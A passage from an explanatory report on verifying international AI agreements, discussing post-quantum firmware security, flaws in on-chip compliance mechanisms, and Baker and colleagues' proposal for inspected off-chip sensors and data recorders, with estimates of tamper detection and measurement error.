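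The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave similar advice about ordinary equipment in guidance issued on 2 December, which Hale (2026) summarised in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA asked operators of national security systems to prioritise firmware signatures and the hardware that anchors secure boot, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. It told operators to plan to replace equipment that can't be updated. From 1 January 2027, new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

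The owner of a restricted accelerator, unlike the operator of a military network, may prefer to keep a chip whose security has been broken. A regulator could require new algorithms in future chips but could not make an unwilling owner give up chips that accept forged licences.

### Moving the checks off the chip

Some researchers doubt that accelerators can be made secure enough for this purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how rival states could verify each other's compliance with a treaty on large-scale AI. They wrote that without a major effort, checks built into AI chips will "likely have irreparable design flaws" that let owners get around them. They thought such flaws especially likely in complicated mechanisms, but said existing mechanisms might prove secure enough.

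Their main reason was that one chip would do two jobs with conflicting demands. Customers pay for speed and early release, while security can require slower circuits and longer testing. Baker and colleagues cited Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel and AMD trusted execution environments and related security hardware. Correcting a flaw in the silicon means replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

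The argument applies more strongly to a trusted execution environment, which has a lot of code, than to Petrie's security blocks. A block that does one thing is easier to examine, but its flaws cannot be corrected. Updatable code needs an update key, which an attacker might steal.

Baker and colleagues proposed putting the checks on separate devices that both states had inspected. Some would record a sample of the data passing between accelerators, and others would measure power use. The owner would declare what work the chips had done, and a small cluster that both states trusted would rerun random parts of it to check that the results matched. Measurements showing more computing than the owner had declared would suggest hidden work. The strongest version of the data recorder is close to flexHEG's guarantee processor, which can also be fitted outside the accelerator.

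Class breaks are still possible with separate devices. Baker and colleagues wanted every party to use the same simple, open design, so one flaw could affect all the devices. They acknowledged that specialised security hardware also has a poor record. But replacing a faulty power sensor costs far less than replacing an accelerator, and the sensor's maker can choose parts for security without slowing the AI work. Keeping the devices off the internet would also make it harder to attack them all at once.

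An owner who could not find a shared flaw would have to tamper with the devices one by one. If a site had 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72, with one sensor per rack, hiding the work of 10,000 accelerators would mean altering the sensors on about 139 racks, a tenth of the total. Inspectors who examined 30 racks at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered sensor, if tampering always left a mark. Each sensor might take little work to alter, but the risk of discovery would grow with the number of accelerators to hide.

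The measurements would be less exact than a report from inside the chip. With an assumed error of 5%, the owner of 300,000 accelerators could hide the work of 15,000 without tampering with a sensor. Recording the data sent between chips is useful only if the data is unencrypted or inspectors have the key, and recording all of it would require redesigned networking hardware. To keep the margin of error small, states might need a device for every accelerator, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions.

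Most of these devices can reveal a violation but not prevent one. With sensors alone, a state that openly broke the agreement could disconnect them and keep using every accelerator. Baker and colleagues also considered sealed servers that block forbidden work, but those would again depend on an enclosure that destroys the chips before an intruder can reach them.
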